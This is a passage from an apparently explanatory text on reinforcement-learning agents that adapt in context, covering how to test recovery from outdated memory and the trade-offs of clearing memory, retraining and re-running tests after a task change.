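- no context at all
- evidence from the current task only
- the same evidence plus records from the old task
- the agent's own history, cut off at the moment of the change.

The drop in reward from the second context to the third measures how much the old records mislead the agent. The old records should show successful play, because the agent can easily ignore poor play. The contexts should otherwise match in length and format. The fourth context shows how well the agent could do if it knew exactly what to forget. Returning to the first task later tests whether the agent has forgotten too much.

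These are mostly proposals, and according to the survey, work on shared benchmarks for such changes has only just begun. The survey finds no adequate theory of how an agent should perform when its limited context mixes valid and outdated evidence. It identifies a likely cause of failure in training sets that contain thousands of tasks but present only one in each context, which teaches the agent to work out its task but not to notice that the task has changed. Networks can learn to handle changes they have trained on, as the one trained on bandits with flipping payouts did.

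### Clearing the memory or retraining

Clearing the memory works best when the problem is outdated information and the operator knows when the task changed. Suppose the task changes once every 1,000 steps. An agent needs 20 steps to learn a task from an empty memory but 50 steps to recover from a misleading one, and it loses half a point on each of these steps. The agent loses 25 points per change if it keeps its memory, and 10 if the operator clears it at the right moment. If the operator instead clears it every 100 steps as a precaution, the agent loses at least 100 points per change, because it has to relearn its task ten times.

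Clearing a memory that contains nothing wrong can also be useful, because it returns the agent to the empty history, where most tests begin. An operator who never lets a lifetime run longer than those in the tests keeps the agent closer to the histories they covered, but the agent loses useful adaptation.

A reset doesn't change the adaptation rule, so the same experience will have the same effect again. If the partner is still misleading or the rewards are still false, the agent will go wrong a second time. Only a change to the weights or to the program around the network can prevent that. The program could, for instance, filter out suspect rewards before they enter the context.

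Shah and colleagues suggest more varied training as a remedy for failures like the one with the anti-expert. In the example above, if even 1% of training partners were bad, a Bayesian agent would abandon one after two penalties. But developers have to anticipate which kinds of variety will matter. In the bandit experiments, training on one form of corruption gave little protection against another.

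Retraining can also make an agent worse at tasks it previously did well. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested agents in a dark room with two goals, one with twice the reward of the other. Retraining raised the average total reward from 144 to 268 when rewards were corrupted to mislead the original agent, but lowered it from 307 to 267 when rewards were accurate. The method also needs reliable labels. When 30% of the bandit labels were the second-best arm, regret with accurate rewards rose from 13 to 26.

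Once the weights change, earlier test results, including passes, no longer describe the agent. The developer has to rerun the whole set of tests, including those for long lifetimes, misleading experience and changes of task, as well as the case that prompted the retraining. Replaying recorded histories through the old and new checkpoints can show where their behaviour differs most, and so where to test first.
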